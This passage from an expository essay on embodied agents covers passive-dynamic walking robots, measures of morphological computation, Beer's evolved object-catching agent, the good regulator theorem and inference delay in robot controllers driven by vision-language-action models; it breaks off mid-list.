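McGeer, an aeronautical engineer by training, modelled his research on the Wright brothers, who mastered gliding before they added an engine. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add power so that they can walk on level ground.

The Cornell robot pushes off with one ankle just after the other foot lands. A small motor stores the energy for each push in a spring. The hip swings freely, and the control program has 68 lines of code. The Delft robot drives its hip with air-powered artificial muscles, using about 30 lines of code and a switch under each foot. Its ankles work like the axles of a skateboard, so the robot steers toward the side it leans to, which helps keep it from falling.

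The MIT robot learns to control its ankle motors by reinforcement learning. Its designers first checked that the body could walk down a ramp with the ankles locked. Before learning, the controller outputs zero for every input, and the robot still walks downhill. On level ground it runs out of energy, so the algorithm only has to learn how to keep an existing gait going. The algorithm learned this within minutes on the physical robot, without a simulation or a model of the robot's mechanics.

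Engineers compare the efficiency of such machines by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance travelled. This ratio has no units, and for an unpowered walker it equals the slope, which was 0.025 for McGeer's machine. The Cornell robot weighs 12.7 kilograms and draws 11 watts at 0.44 metres per second, so its cost of transport is 11 / (12.7 × 9.81 × 0.44), or about 0.2. A walking person has about the same cost of transport.

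These machines are usually compared with Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, which controlled every joint at all times. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) estimated Asimo's cost of transport at 3.2 from its weight, its battery capacity and a reported half-hour of walking at 1.6 kilometres per hour. Those inputs give 3.4, and the estimate assumes that the walk fully drained the battery.

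| Machine | Control | Total cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot | one timed ankle push per step | 0.2 |
| Delft robot | hip muscles switched once per step | 5.3 |
| MIT robot | learned ankle control, 200 updates a second | 10.5 |
| Asimo | continuous control of every joint | 3.2 (estimate) |

The Delft robot has the shortest program but uses more energy for its weight than Asimo, so the table does not support the common claim that simple control saves energy. Most of the extra energy has little to do with walking. The Delft robot loses energy when it reduces the pressure of its stored gas, and the MIT robot carries a powerful computer on a body of less than 3 kilograms. If we count only the mechanical work of the muscles, the Delft robot's figure falls to 0.08.

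The Cornell robot is efficient because its designers made low energy use their main goal and arranged for its motors never to brake a moving limb. The trade-off is that it can only walk forward, and even when best tuned it succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts. Asimo, by contrast, could turn, climb stairs and stand on one foot.

### One action and one policy

The unpowered walker's POMDP has one action, "do nothing", so it has one possible policy, which is optimal only because there are no alternatives.

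Suppose the modeller gives a reward of 1 for every completed step, and the machine completes each step with probability *p* and otherwise falls and stays down. The value of the policy is then

V = p / (1 − γp)

With the discount factor γ and *p* both at 0.99, the value is about 50. If rust stiffens the hip and *p* falls to 0.5, the value drops to about 1. The policy is the same and optimal in both cases, so optimality doesn't distinguish a walker that collapses at the top of the ramp from one that reaches the bottom.

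The standard model represents the walker's ability to walk entirely in the transition probabilities, and has no term that attributes any of it to the agent. One response is that the walker is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues would agree, since the walker would not adapt if its movements had different effects. McGeer and the walker together would count as an agent by their criterion, because McGeer adjusted the legs until it walked.

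The MIT robot is harder to dismiss this way because it has a policy and improves it. A POMDP correctly describes its learning, with the controller as the agent and everything downstream of the ankle commands as the environment. But that description starts after the designers have shaped the feet and distributed the mass in a way that lets the robot walk downhill even with a policy of zeros. Comparing robots only by their learned policies would miss why this one learned so quickly.

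### Measuring what the body contributes

Researchers call the contribution of body and surroundings to behaviour, beyond what the controller supplies, morphological computation. Zahedi and Ay, in *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013), proposed ways of measuring it. One of their measures asks how much the old state of the world, W, reveals about the new state, W′, to someone who already knows the action, A. "World" here includes the body. The measure is the conditional mutual information

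I(W′; W | A) = Σ p(w′, w, a) · log₂ [ p(w′ | w, a) / p(w′ | a) ]

The measure equals the uncertainty about the next state W′ given the motor commands A, minus the uncertainty that remains given both A and the old state W. If the motor commands alone determined the next state, knowing the old state would not reduce the uncertainty, and the measure would be zero. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) applies the measure to models of a hopping person, one driven by muscles and the other by electric motors.

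We can see how the measure behaves by comparing three rules for the next state when W and A are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| Rule for the next state | Uncertainty given A | Uncertainty given A and W | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| W′ = A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| W′ = W | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| W′ = W XOR A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

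The first two results are expected, because the command determines the outcome in the first case and has no effect in the second. The third rule describes a knee latch with a toggle command, which opens the latch if it is closed and closes it if it is open. The latch's old position and the command together determine its new position, but neither alone gives any information about it. Yet the measure is the same as for a latch that commands don't affect. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the body produced the behaviour by itself.

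*Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh, 2015) deals with this by splitting the measure into unique information, which only the old state carries about the new one, and synergistic information, which appears only when state and action are taken together. The unique part is 1 bit for W′ = W and 0 for XOR. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh prefer the unique part as the measure of morphological computation because it fits examples like the passive walker, which has no control for the body to combine with. Their own test uses a simulated world with binary variables.

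Even after the split, the measure depends on the controller's policy as well as the body. Suppose that W′ = W, so the command still has no effect on the world, but the controller now copies the state it observes, so A = W. The action then reveals the old state, and the measure falls from 1 bit to 0 even though the body hasn't changed. An engineer therefore can't use the measure to rank bodies without also specifying how the controller behaves.

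The result also depends on when the researcher samples the motion. An unpowered walker in a perfectly regular gait is in the same state at the start of every step, so samples taken once per step give 0 bits. If the researcher records eight evenly spaced phases of each step, every phase predicts the next, and the measure is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A boulder lying still in one of eight equally likely resting places would also score 3 bits, because the measure detects dependence on the past whether or not the result is useful.

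Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, objects to separating the body's contribution from the controller's. He argues that a chip computes through the physical arrangement of its circuits, so its computation is as morphological as a leg's. He would classify computations by how they work, for example as digital or mechanical, rather than by whether they happen in a brain or a body. He is right that the line between A and W does not separate computing from mere physics, but it is still useful to an engineer, who can change a program more quickly than machine a new leg. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh compare their division to the one Sutton and Barto draw between agent and environment, and it has the same limitation. W includes both the legs and the slope, so the measure cannot separate the body's contribution from the ground's.

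### Cheap control

A designer may care more about how large a controller a given body needs than about bits. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) answer this question in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, using a type of POMDP that treats the body as part of the world. They observe that many different policies produce exactly the same behaviour because the body prevents their differences from having any effect. A controller only needs to be able to produce one policy from each group that produces the same behaviour.

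A walking machine's knee might have two possible sensor readings and four commands: "up", "fast up", "down" and "fast down". For each reading, a policy has to specify four probabilities that sum to 1, which leaves three free numbers per reading, or six in total. If the knee can move only one notch per time step, "fast up" has the same effect as "up", and "fast down" the same as "down". The knee's behaviour then depends only on the total probability of moving up after each reading, so two numbers are enough to describe everything it can do. Montúfar and colleagues call this count, here two, the embodied behaviour dimension, *d*. In general, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, where |S| is the number of sensor readings and |A| the number of actions, and *d* is usually much smaller.

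Sensors also simplify the control problem. In one example, a robot in a maze has two eyes, each with eight possible readings. Only 15 of the 64 combinations ever occur, because the eyes partly measure the same walls.

Montúfar and colleagues then prove a bound for one type of controller, a neural network with a single layer of hidden units that switch on and off at random. The network can produce every behaviour in a given set if the number of hidden units *m* satisfies

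m ≥ |S| + d − 1

where |S| now counts only the sensor readings that occur during those behaviours.

They tested the bound on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint's position and each command took one of 16 values, which gave the network 48 binary inputs and 48 binary outputs. The target was a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three move. They discarded rare readings from 100,000 recorded time steps, counted 63 sensor states and estimated *d* at 3, so the bound was 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units. They then trained 100 networks of every size from 1 to 100 hidden units and measured how far the robot walked in 30 seconds with each one. The target gait covers 20.6 metres in that time, and the robot came close to this distance with the best networks of about 65 hidden units.

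By comparison, a network of this type would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units to represent every possible policy for 48 inputs and 48 outputs, according to another of their theorems. Much of this difference comes from the narrower task rather than from the body. The small network has to produce only one gait, while the large one would have to produce every possible response to every possible reading.

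The experiment also provides little evidence about passive dynamics, because each simulated leg was strong enough to lift the entire robot and inertia played no significant role in the gait. The recorded gait came from an even simpler controller, which sent a repeating wave to each joint and used no sensors. So 65 is a good estimate of what this type of network needs to imitate the gait, but it is not the minimum control that the gait requires.

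The theory matters more than the hexapod for choosing between formal models. Montúfar and colleagues keep the usual boundary between agent and body, and still derive how the body reduces the size of the controller. They add a measure of the policy's complexity, which expected reward leaves out, but they don't need a new kind of agent.

### Strong motors and learned control

Unlike McGeer, most builders of legged robots put a motor at each main joint, and they increasingly train the controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (Chen, 2026), a classification of published work, cites the four-legged robot ANYmal, whose controllers learned in simulation to walk, run and recover from falls and then worked on the real machine. In April 2025 the motor-driven humanoid Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about 2 hours and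 40 minutes, with three battery changes.

These robots are evidence against the idea that good walking depends on a body that nearly walks by itself. A passive gait suits a narrow range of slopes and speeds, and a useful robot also has to stop, turn, carry loads and get up. Strong motors let the controller override the natural swing of the legs when a task requires it. As computing became cheaper, it became less valuable to build a specialised body that needs less control. McGeer himself expected practical walkers to need power and some active control, particularly for sideways balance.

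The energy argument has held up better, since a robot that needs three battery changes in a race would benefit from letting its legs swing freely. Designers can encourage this within the standard model by subtracting energy use from the reward, so that the learner is rewarded for using the body's natural motion. But how much energy a policy can save depends on the body. If heavy gearing stops a knee from swinging freely, no policy can make it swing without using energy.

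Chen distinguishes between a body's contribution to behaviour and its contribution to how a machine acquires an ability. The walkers show only the first. The MIT robot suggests the second, but its designers did not run the same algorithm on a less suitable body. A later section covers experiments that provide evidence on the second point by changing the body and the controller together.

### Why switching off is not neutral

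An industrial arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safer when it loses power, because brakes lock its joints and it stays where it is. For a robot that has to balance, cutting the power is an action with large effects. Treat a humanoid as a stiff pole with its mass one metre above its ankles. If the motors go limp while it leans by an angle θ₀, the lean grows approximately as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh( t · √(g/l) )

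where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* the height of the mass. A lean of 1 degree reaches 30 degrees in about 1.3 seconds. A real humanoid may go down sooner, because its knees fold.

The effect depends on the body and on what the robot is doing. The MIT robot's feet are so broad and gently curved that most of its failed attempts at walking ended with it standing still. In *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, Coleman and Ruina (1997) describe an unpowered walker they built that is stable while moving but unstable in every standing position, so it falls if it is halted.

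Safety standards for machinery already distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the motors bring the machine to rest before they lose power. A balancing robot generally needs a controlled stop, such as crouching or sitting down before the power is cut. But this takes time, during which the robot can still hit someone, and it relies on the sensors, motors and software whose failure may be the reason for stopping. An immediate power cut avoids that dependence, but a balancing robot, unlike a bolted arm, then falls on whatever is beside it. In 2025 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

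A POMDP can represent all of this if the modeller includes "power off" among the actions and sets its transition probabilities to reflect that it is harmless when the robot is sitting but will probably cause a fall in mid-stride. It is a mistake to treat "off" as the absence of an action. Some proposals for limiting the side effects of AI systems compare each action with doing nothing. For a 50-kilogram humanoid on one leg, doing nothing means falling over, so almost any movement would look harmless by comparison. A designer who wants a safe baseline has to choose a posture that the body can hold without power and a way for the robot to reach it from whatever position it is in.

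## A simulated agent that catches falling objects

The passive walkers owe their behaviour almost entirely to their mechanics. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) studied nearly the opposite kind of agent, with a very simple simulated body and a small artificial nervous system. Objects fall towards it, and it catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer worked out in detail how it tells them apart, and concluded that the ability belongs to the nervous system, the body and the falling object together. He therefore describes the agent and its environment as a coupled system, in which each affects the other. Describing them this way is the main mathematical alternative to describing an agent by its policy.

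### The agent and its training

The agent is a disc 30 units wide that can move only left and right. Its eye has seven rays that fan out upwards over an angle of 30 degrees. An object that crosses a ray excites the corresponding sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and drive two motor neurons that push the body in opposite directions. Each object starts up to 50 units to the left or right of the agent and falls at constant speed. The objects are circles 30 units across and diamonds with sides of 30 units, so a circle fits exactly inside a diamond and the two differ only at the corners.

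Every neuron has a state *s* that changes continuously according to an equation of the form

τ · ds/dt = −s + (weighted input from sensors and other neurons)

The time constant τ determines how slowly the neuron responds. Because *s* takes time to change, it is still affected by earlier inputs, so the network can respond differently to the same view depending on what came before.

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm instead of programming a method for recognising shapes. The algorithm varied the connection strengths, time constants and other settings of a population of networks and favoured those that scored higher. Each fall scored 1 − *d* for a circle and *d* for a diamond, where *d* is the horizontal distance between agent and object when they draw level, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

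Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that averaged over 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 falls that the algorithm used for evaluation, and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 falls from random positions. These figures are average distance scores, not the percentage of objects the agent handled correctly. Some of its failures are unavoidable. The network, the body and the scene are all symmetrical, so if a diamond starts exactly overhead, nothing moves the agent to either side, and it catches the diamond.

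### How the agent tells a circle from a diamond

The agent moves underneath the object and then sweeps back and forth below it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops beneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses where it would have turned back for a circle, then moves further away. Seven rays give a very coarse image, and Beer thinks the sweeping probably amplifies the small differences between the shapes.

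The agent tells objects apart by their width. A single corner on the left or right makes the agent avoid an object, while the corner pointing down at the agent has almost no effect. The agent treats objects up to about 33 units wide as circles, whatever their exact shape.

Beer also tested when the agent decides by swapping a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, in mid-fall. As he delayed the swap, the outcome flipped several times, and the agent became firmly committed only when it had almost finished catching or avoiding the object. If the agent had decided at a particular moment, only swaps before that moment would have changed the outcome. In another test, he held objects still at various heights. At one height close to the agent, it moved under a diamond and away from a circle, the opposite of its normal behaviour, so the network does not contain a simple rule that links circles to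 approach.

To find the mechanism, Beer calculated the steady speed the agent would reach if an object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. The result is a map with regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it comes to rest. During a real fall, the object keeps moving before the neurons have settled, so the agent's speed lags behind the speed on the map, an effect Beer calls "neuronal inertia". The agent sweeps because this inertia carries it past the object and the next approach region turns it back. With a circle, the agent eventually enters the resting region with too little inertia to leave it. A diamond is wider, so the avoidance regions are larger and push the agent away before it can come to rest. When Beer reduced the inertia by making the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling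 the shapes apart.

Beer also tested this explanation by using it to make a prediction. The agent tends to catch diamonds about 40 units wide, although it avoids most that are a little narrower or wider. Widening an object moves the resting region upwards, so the agent reaches it on an earlier sweep. Beer reasoned that two more sweeps remained, and that the agent should therefore also catch diamonds in two ranges of greater width. He found both, starting at about 48 and 59 units, close to the values he had calculated. This is good evidence that he had identified what produces this agent's behaviour. He had not analysed other agents evolved on the task in the same way, and they may work differently.

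### Equations for a coupled system

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, had already proposed a general framework of this kind. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) writes the coupled equations as

dxₐ/dt = fₐ( xₐ, O(xₑ) )

dxₑ/dt = fₑ( xₑ, C(xₐ) )

Here xₐ is the state of the agent and xₑ the state of the environment. The function O gives what the agent senses of the environment, and C gives what the agent does to it. Each system's state sets parameters of the other's dynamics. If O(xₑ) stays fixed, the first equation describes an agent with certain resting states and ways of approaching them. If O(xₑ) changes, those resting states move or disappear. A sensory input therefore changes how the agent's state develops rather than putting the agent into a particular state, and the result depends on the state it was already in. Beer's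 map of settled speeds applies this idea by fixing the input at one value after another.

The falling-object task needs 16 such equations, one for each of the 14 neurons and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. The coupling is asymmetric, because the object falls at the same speed whatever the agent does, and the agent can change only their horizontal separation. The body also matters less here than the word "embodied" might suggest, because the motor neurons set its velocity directly, as if it had no mass. The overshooting therefore comes from the neurons. The study supports Beer's claims about timing and active sensing better than it supports claims about morphological computation.

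A POMDP can represent all of this. The network is a policy with memory, the evolutionary score is a reward, and the object's position and shape are part of the environment's state. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) gives a discrete-time version of the coupled system with an explicit policy. The agent's internal state determines a motor command, the command changes the external state, and a sensor reading of the new external state updates the internal one. Specifying a particular policy therefore turns the standard model into a coupled system, and the two descriptions are closely related mathematically.

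They serve different purposes, though. Decision theory compares policies in a fixed environment to find the one with the highest expected reward. Beer studies how one agent and its environment develop together over time, for instance where the combined system comes to rest and how small a change in width reverses the outcome. A complete table of the network's policy would include the reversed response to a motionless diamond nearby. This response is harmless because, in a normal fall, the agent has already moved away by the time the diamond gets that close. The table would not show this, because it depends on the policy and the environment together.

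The coupled equations have no term for a goal, a reward or a ranking of actions. An agent that caught diamonds and avoided circles would obey equations of the same form. In Beer's study, the goal appears only in the scoring rule of the evolutionary algorithm, outside the 16 equations. In his 1995 framework, an agent is well adapted if the joint trajectories satisfy a given constraint, but the framework doesn't derive that constraint from the dynamics. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer writes that the idea of a dynamical system is by itself "too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything".

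The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose work in the 1950s anticipated much of this approach, suggested a possible missing constraint. According to *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* (Agmon, 2014), he called an organism's organisation good if it keeps "essential variables", such as body temperature, within the limits for survival. A later section examines whether self-maintenance can supply an agent's goals, but it could not have supplied those of Beer's agent, which survives whether or not it catches anything.

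The formalism also has no separate place for the body. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* gives the example of an agent made of a single rod. If an engineer replaces the rod with two rods and a joint, the supposedly external state space has to change, along with the rules for how it evolves and what the sensors detect. Beer's own equations also tie the external state to the body, since they measure the object's position from the agent's midline. An engineer therefore could not move the same agent to a new environment, or put a new body into the same environment, just by replacing one equation.

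The method is also hard to scale. Beer could not fully visualise even 16 dimensions and relied on well-chosen projections. Agmon observes that most agents built and analysed this way perform only one kind of action, whereas animals switch between many.

### Whether a regulator has to be a model

In 1970 Ashby and his colleague Roger Conant published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable condition, as a thermostat does for a room. By "model" they meant that the regulator corresponds structurally to the system and behaves like a simplified version of it. They concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to begin by building a model.

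Beer's agent looks like a counterexample. He found no neuron or group of neurons that stood for a circle, a corner or the width of an object. Individual interneurons become active several times during a single fall, whether the object is a circle or a diamond. He agrees that the network's internal state is essential to the behaviour, but points out that all physical systems have internal states. A representation in the traditional sense has to stand in for something outside the agent and have its causal effects because it does so, and he found nothing in the network that fit this definition.

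The conflict is less direct than it seems, partly because Conant and Ashby proved less than their title claims. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it allows for good regulators that are not models. Beer's task may also be too easy to need a model. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1995 that representations matter most in "representation-hungry" tasks, such as reasoning about things that are absent. Beer concedes that this criticism has some truth for his agent, whose object is always in front of it. Clark still praised the study in a commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, as a concrete example of what dynamical analysis can help us understand.

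### Regulation as consistent belief

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which covers every good regulator. It replaces Conant and Ashby's structural correspondence with beliefs that an observer attributes to the regulator. A room with a heater illustrates how it works.

Suppose the temperature is always a whole number of degrees and the controller has two states, On and Off. In each time step, the temperature rises by 1 degree if the controller is On and falls by 1 degree if it is Off. A sensor then reports "cold" if the new temperature is 19 or below, "hot" if it is 22 or above, and "mild" otherwise. The controller switches to On after "cold" and to Off after "hot", and stays as it is after "mild".

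The theorem treats agent and environment as two machines. The agent has a set of states X, a function *r* that gives the action for each state, and a function *u* that gives its next state after a sensor report. The environment has a set of states Y and a function *e* that takes its current state and the agent's action and gives its next state and a report. Coupling them produces a single system in which

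(x, y) → ( u(x, s), y′ ), where (y′, s) = e( y, r(x) )

An observer then chooses a good set, G, of all the combinations of agent and environment states that count as acceptable. For the heater, let G contain all temperatures from 19 to 22 with the controller in either state, which makes eight combinations. The equation above determines what follows each of them.

| Now | Report | Next |
|---|---|---|
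| On, 19 | mild | On, 20 |
| On, 20 | mild | On, 21 |
| On, 21 | hot | Off, 22 |
| On, 22 | hot | Off, 23 (too warm) |
| Off, 22 | mild | Off, 21 |
| Off, 21 | mild | Off, 20 |
| Off, 20 | cold | On, 19 |
| Off, 19 | cold | On, 18 (too cold) |

A regulating set, R, is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. Here, R consists of six combinations that form a cycle: On with 19, 20 or 21, and Off with 20, 21 or 22. The other two have acceptable temperatures, but the next step takes the room out of range. An agent is defined as a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

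The observer can now derive beliefs from the regulating set R. The belief attached to a controller state *x*, written ψ(x), is the set of all environment states that occur together with *x* in R.

| Controller state | Attributed belief about the temperature |
|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20, 21 or 22 |

These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew only that the temperature was 19, 20 or 21, and who then ran the heater, would expect 20, 21 or 22. If the sensor reported "mild", they could conclude that it was 20 or 21. The controller stays On after this report, and its attributed belief, "19, 20 or 21", includes both possibilities. If the sensor reported "hot", the person would know that the temperature was exactly 22. The controller switches to Off, with the belief "20, 21 or 22". This is vaguer than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit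 an agent to forget information. They do not permit it to rule out something that the evidence leaves open. In symbols, the requirement is

update( ψ(x), r(x), s ) ⊆ ψ( u(x, s) )

for every state *x* and report *s*, where "update" gives the environment states that are still possible after the action and the report. The same check works for Off. After "mild" the possible temperatures are 20 and 21, and after "cold" the only one is 19, which belongs to the belief attached to On.

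The observer also attributes a goal to each controller state, consisting of the environment states that G allows with it. For both On and Off, the goal is a temperature from 19 to 22. According to the theorem, R is a regulating set if and only if the beliefs update consistently, at least one agent state has a nonempty belief, and every belief lies within the corresponding goal. The proof is short because each condition on the beliefs restates one condition on R. For example, the beliefs update consistently exactly when the system never leaves R, and they lie within the goals exactly when R lies within G.

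Because the good set contains combinations of states, it can also describe agents that regulate themselves. For example, the observer might require a certain body temperature and place no condition on the environment. The beliefs the observer attributes to the agent are still about the environment, so an organism that regulates its own body counts as having a model of its environment.

### What attributed beliefs can explain

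Virgo and colleagues call this "as-if" agency. The observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use, and each choice affects the beliefs. Suppose the observer of the heater accepts temperatures from 18 to 23. The six combinations still form a regulating set, but so does a larger set that pairs On with 18 to 22 and Off with 19 to 23. The state On can then mean "19 to 21" or "18 to 22", although the device has not changed.

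The dynamics still limit which beliefs an observer can attribute to the controller. An observer who models the room correctly cannot treat Off as the belief that the temperature is exactly 20. From 20, the room cools to 19 and then warms, and the controller next switches to Off at 22, which contradicts the belief. To that extent, the attribution depends on facts about the heater and the room.

Some of these beliefs are trivial. Virgo and colleagues' example is a doorstop, which has one state, one action and no sensor. It keeps the door open, so it is a good regulator, and the theorem assigns it a belief that never changes. An unpowered walker also gets an unchanging belief if the observer counts its legs and the slope as environment, leaving the agent a single state. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They expect most interesting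 systems to fall in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a belief is. Because a good regulator's beliefs can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

The definition also counts an agent as a good regulator if it succeeds from a single starting condition, even if it fails from all others. But from that condition it has to succeed at every later step, with no allowance for chance. The theorem applies to deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems is not obvious. A POMDP can weigh a small risk of a cold room against the cost of heating, but this framework cannot.

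The theorem does not directly apply to Beer's agent, because the agent's equations are continuous and each fall ends. To apply it, a modeller could approximate the equations with small time steps, include the object's shape in the environment's state, freeze everything at the end of a fall, and exclude only wrong outcomes from the good set. The largest regulating set would then contain every combination of network state, position and shape from which the agent succeeds. The belief attached to a network state would be a list of the situations in which that state leads to success. A researcher would have to know how each fall ends before writing the list, so the belief could not explain why the fall ends that way.

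The theorem thus shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but it doesn't reconcile them. An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to any successful regulator, even though Beer found no neurons that represent width, because the theorem doesn't require such neurons. Virgo and colleagues say that their models arise from the dynamics and are not meant to explain them. They call models and dynamical coupling two sides of the same coin and note a resemblance to the free energy principle, which a later section covers. Beer warned in 2003 that if "representation" came to mean only an internal state correlated with something outside, the claim that minds use representations would lose its empirical content. His warning also applies to attributed beliefs, unless someone shows that they predict behaviour that is unclear from the coupled equations or too laborious to calculate from them.

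For safety work, the regulating set may be more useful than the beliefs. When the heater is On at 22 degrees or Off at 19, the temperature is acceptable but will be out of range one step later. A monitor that checks only the temperature would miss both cases, so it needs to check the controller's state too. An engineer using a POMDP can get the same warning by adding the controller's state to the model's state, but must first realise that the controller needs monitoring.

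## A large model driving a robot arm in real time

In Beer's equations, the agent's neurons and the falling object change at the same time, whereas in a POMDP the agent and the environment take turns. The policy receives an observation and returns an action, and the environment moves to its next state only when it has that action. How long the policy takes to choose therefore has no effect on what happens next. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav et al., 2025) calls such models "pausable".

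A simulator can pause its world while the controller computes. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, divide a typical simulated experiment into six stages of computation, and the simulated world advances during only one. A real arm keeps moving during all six, so its controller always acts on slightly old information. The researchers trained a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, to reach for target points. The arm learned less well when they added artificial delays or replaced the network cable with Wi-Fi. It sent its joint positions every 8 milliseconds, and these readings arrived 7.8 to 8.6 milliseconds apart by cable but 0.2 to 127 milliseconds apart over Wi-Fi.

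Controllers have become much larger since then. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many VLAs have billions of parameters, and they often run on a separate computer because the hardware they need is hard to fit on a robot. A POMDP treats both a VLA and a tiny controller as if they answered instantly.

### Inference delay

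Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the inference delay *d* as the number of control steps that pass between an observation and the action computed from it. If the computation takes time δ and the robot needs a new command every Δt, then

d = ⌊ δ / Δt ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A robot that takes 50 commands a second has a Δt of 20 milliseconds. The VLA π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, computes its actions in 76 milliseconds. Dividing by 20 gives 3.8, so the delay is 3 steps. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, needs 321 milliseconds even in a version that its developers optimised for speed, which makes the delay 16 steps. A part that slips out of the gripper falls about 3 centimetres in the first case and half a metre in the second.

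The location of the computer can matter as much as the size of the model. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The delay is 0 steps on a data-centre processor next to the robot, but 13 steps if the robot reaches the same processor through a 4G mobile network and a slow cloud connection.

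### Adding the pending actions to the state

The usual repair is state augmentation, which keeps the POMDP and adds variables to its state. If the delay is always three steps, three actions are already on their way whenever the agent chooses another. The modeller adds these pending actions to the state:

x = (s, p₁, p₂, p₃)

The environment then carries out p₁, the queue moves up, and the agent's new choice *a* joins the end:

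x′ = (s′, p₂, p₃, a), where s′ has probability T(s′ | s, p₁)

The next augmented state depends only on the current one and the new action, so the process is Markov again and standard methods apply.

However, the state space grows quickly with the delay. With 10 possible actions and a delay of 3, the queue can hold 10³ = 1,000 different sequences, so each original state becomes 1,000 states. With a delay of 16, the factor is 10¹⁶. A table with a row for each state would then be too large, but a neural network can take the pending actions as additional inputs. For a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, an action consists of 14 numbers, so 16 pending actions add 224 inputs, far fewer than the pixels in a camera image.

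Anokin and colleagues explain why leaving pending actions out of the state disrupts learning. If a policy acts on an observation that is one step old, the result of its action also depends on the action taken in between, which the same policy chose. As the policy changes during training, the same observation and action lead to different results, so the environment appears to keep changing. Adding the intermediate action to the state removes the problem.

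Augmentation compensates for a delay without shortening it, as Mahmood and colleagues point out. The agent knows which actions are coming, but it cannot know about a chance event that happens while it computes. Anokin and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss. In a worst-case environment, the reward lost over *t* steps grows at least in proportion to

t · (1 − pᵈ)

where *p* is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If *p* is 0.95, the term in brackets is 0.14 for a delay of 3 and 0.56 for a delay of 16. Most environments are kinder than the worst case, so these numbers illustrate a tendency and don't predict how an actual robot will perform.

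Augmentation also requires the modeller to supply the delay *d*, even though *d* depends partly on the agent. If each layer of a plain network takes the same time, a network with twice as many layers acts on information twice as old. This remains true if the layers work in parallel on successive images, because each image still has to pass through all of them. A shallower network responds sooner but can represent fewer policies. Anokin and colleagues add shortcuts so that the newest observation passes through few layers and older ones through more. In many of their simulated tasks, the resulting agents performed almost as well as an ideal agent with no delay, provided each layer was fast.

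An engineer who compares a shallow network with a deep one is therefore comparing policies in two different augmented POMDPs, and neither POMDP includes the choice between the networks. An agent that decides while running whether to think for longer is even harder to model. The modeller can add "keep computing" to the actions and the half-finished computation to the state. But this moves the agent's own processor into the environment, and deciding whether to keep computing also takes time.

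### Real-time chunking

A new decision must be added to the queue of pending actions at every control step. A model that takes 16 steps to compute each decision can keep up only if the hardware runs many overlapping computations. Most VLAs instead produce a chunk, a sequence of future actions, in a single computation. π0.5 produces 50 actions at a time, or one second of movement, and the robot commonly carries out about half before switching to the next chunk.

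If the robot waits for each new chunk, it stops and starts. If it keeps moving and switches to the new chunk when it is ready, the two movements may not join smoothly. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the robot over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, so switching halfway requires a violent acceleration. Averaging the two chunks makes the movement gentler but steers the robot towards the obstacle.

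Real-time chunking computes the new chunk as a continuation of the old one. It requires no retraining and works with VLAs that generate actions by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a chunk over several steps.

1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, a background process waits until a minimum number of actions have run.
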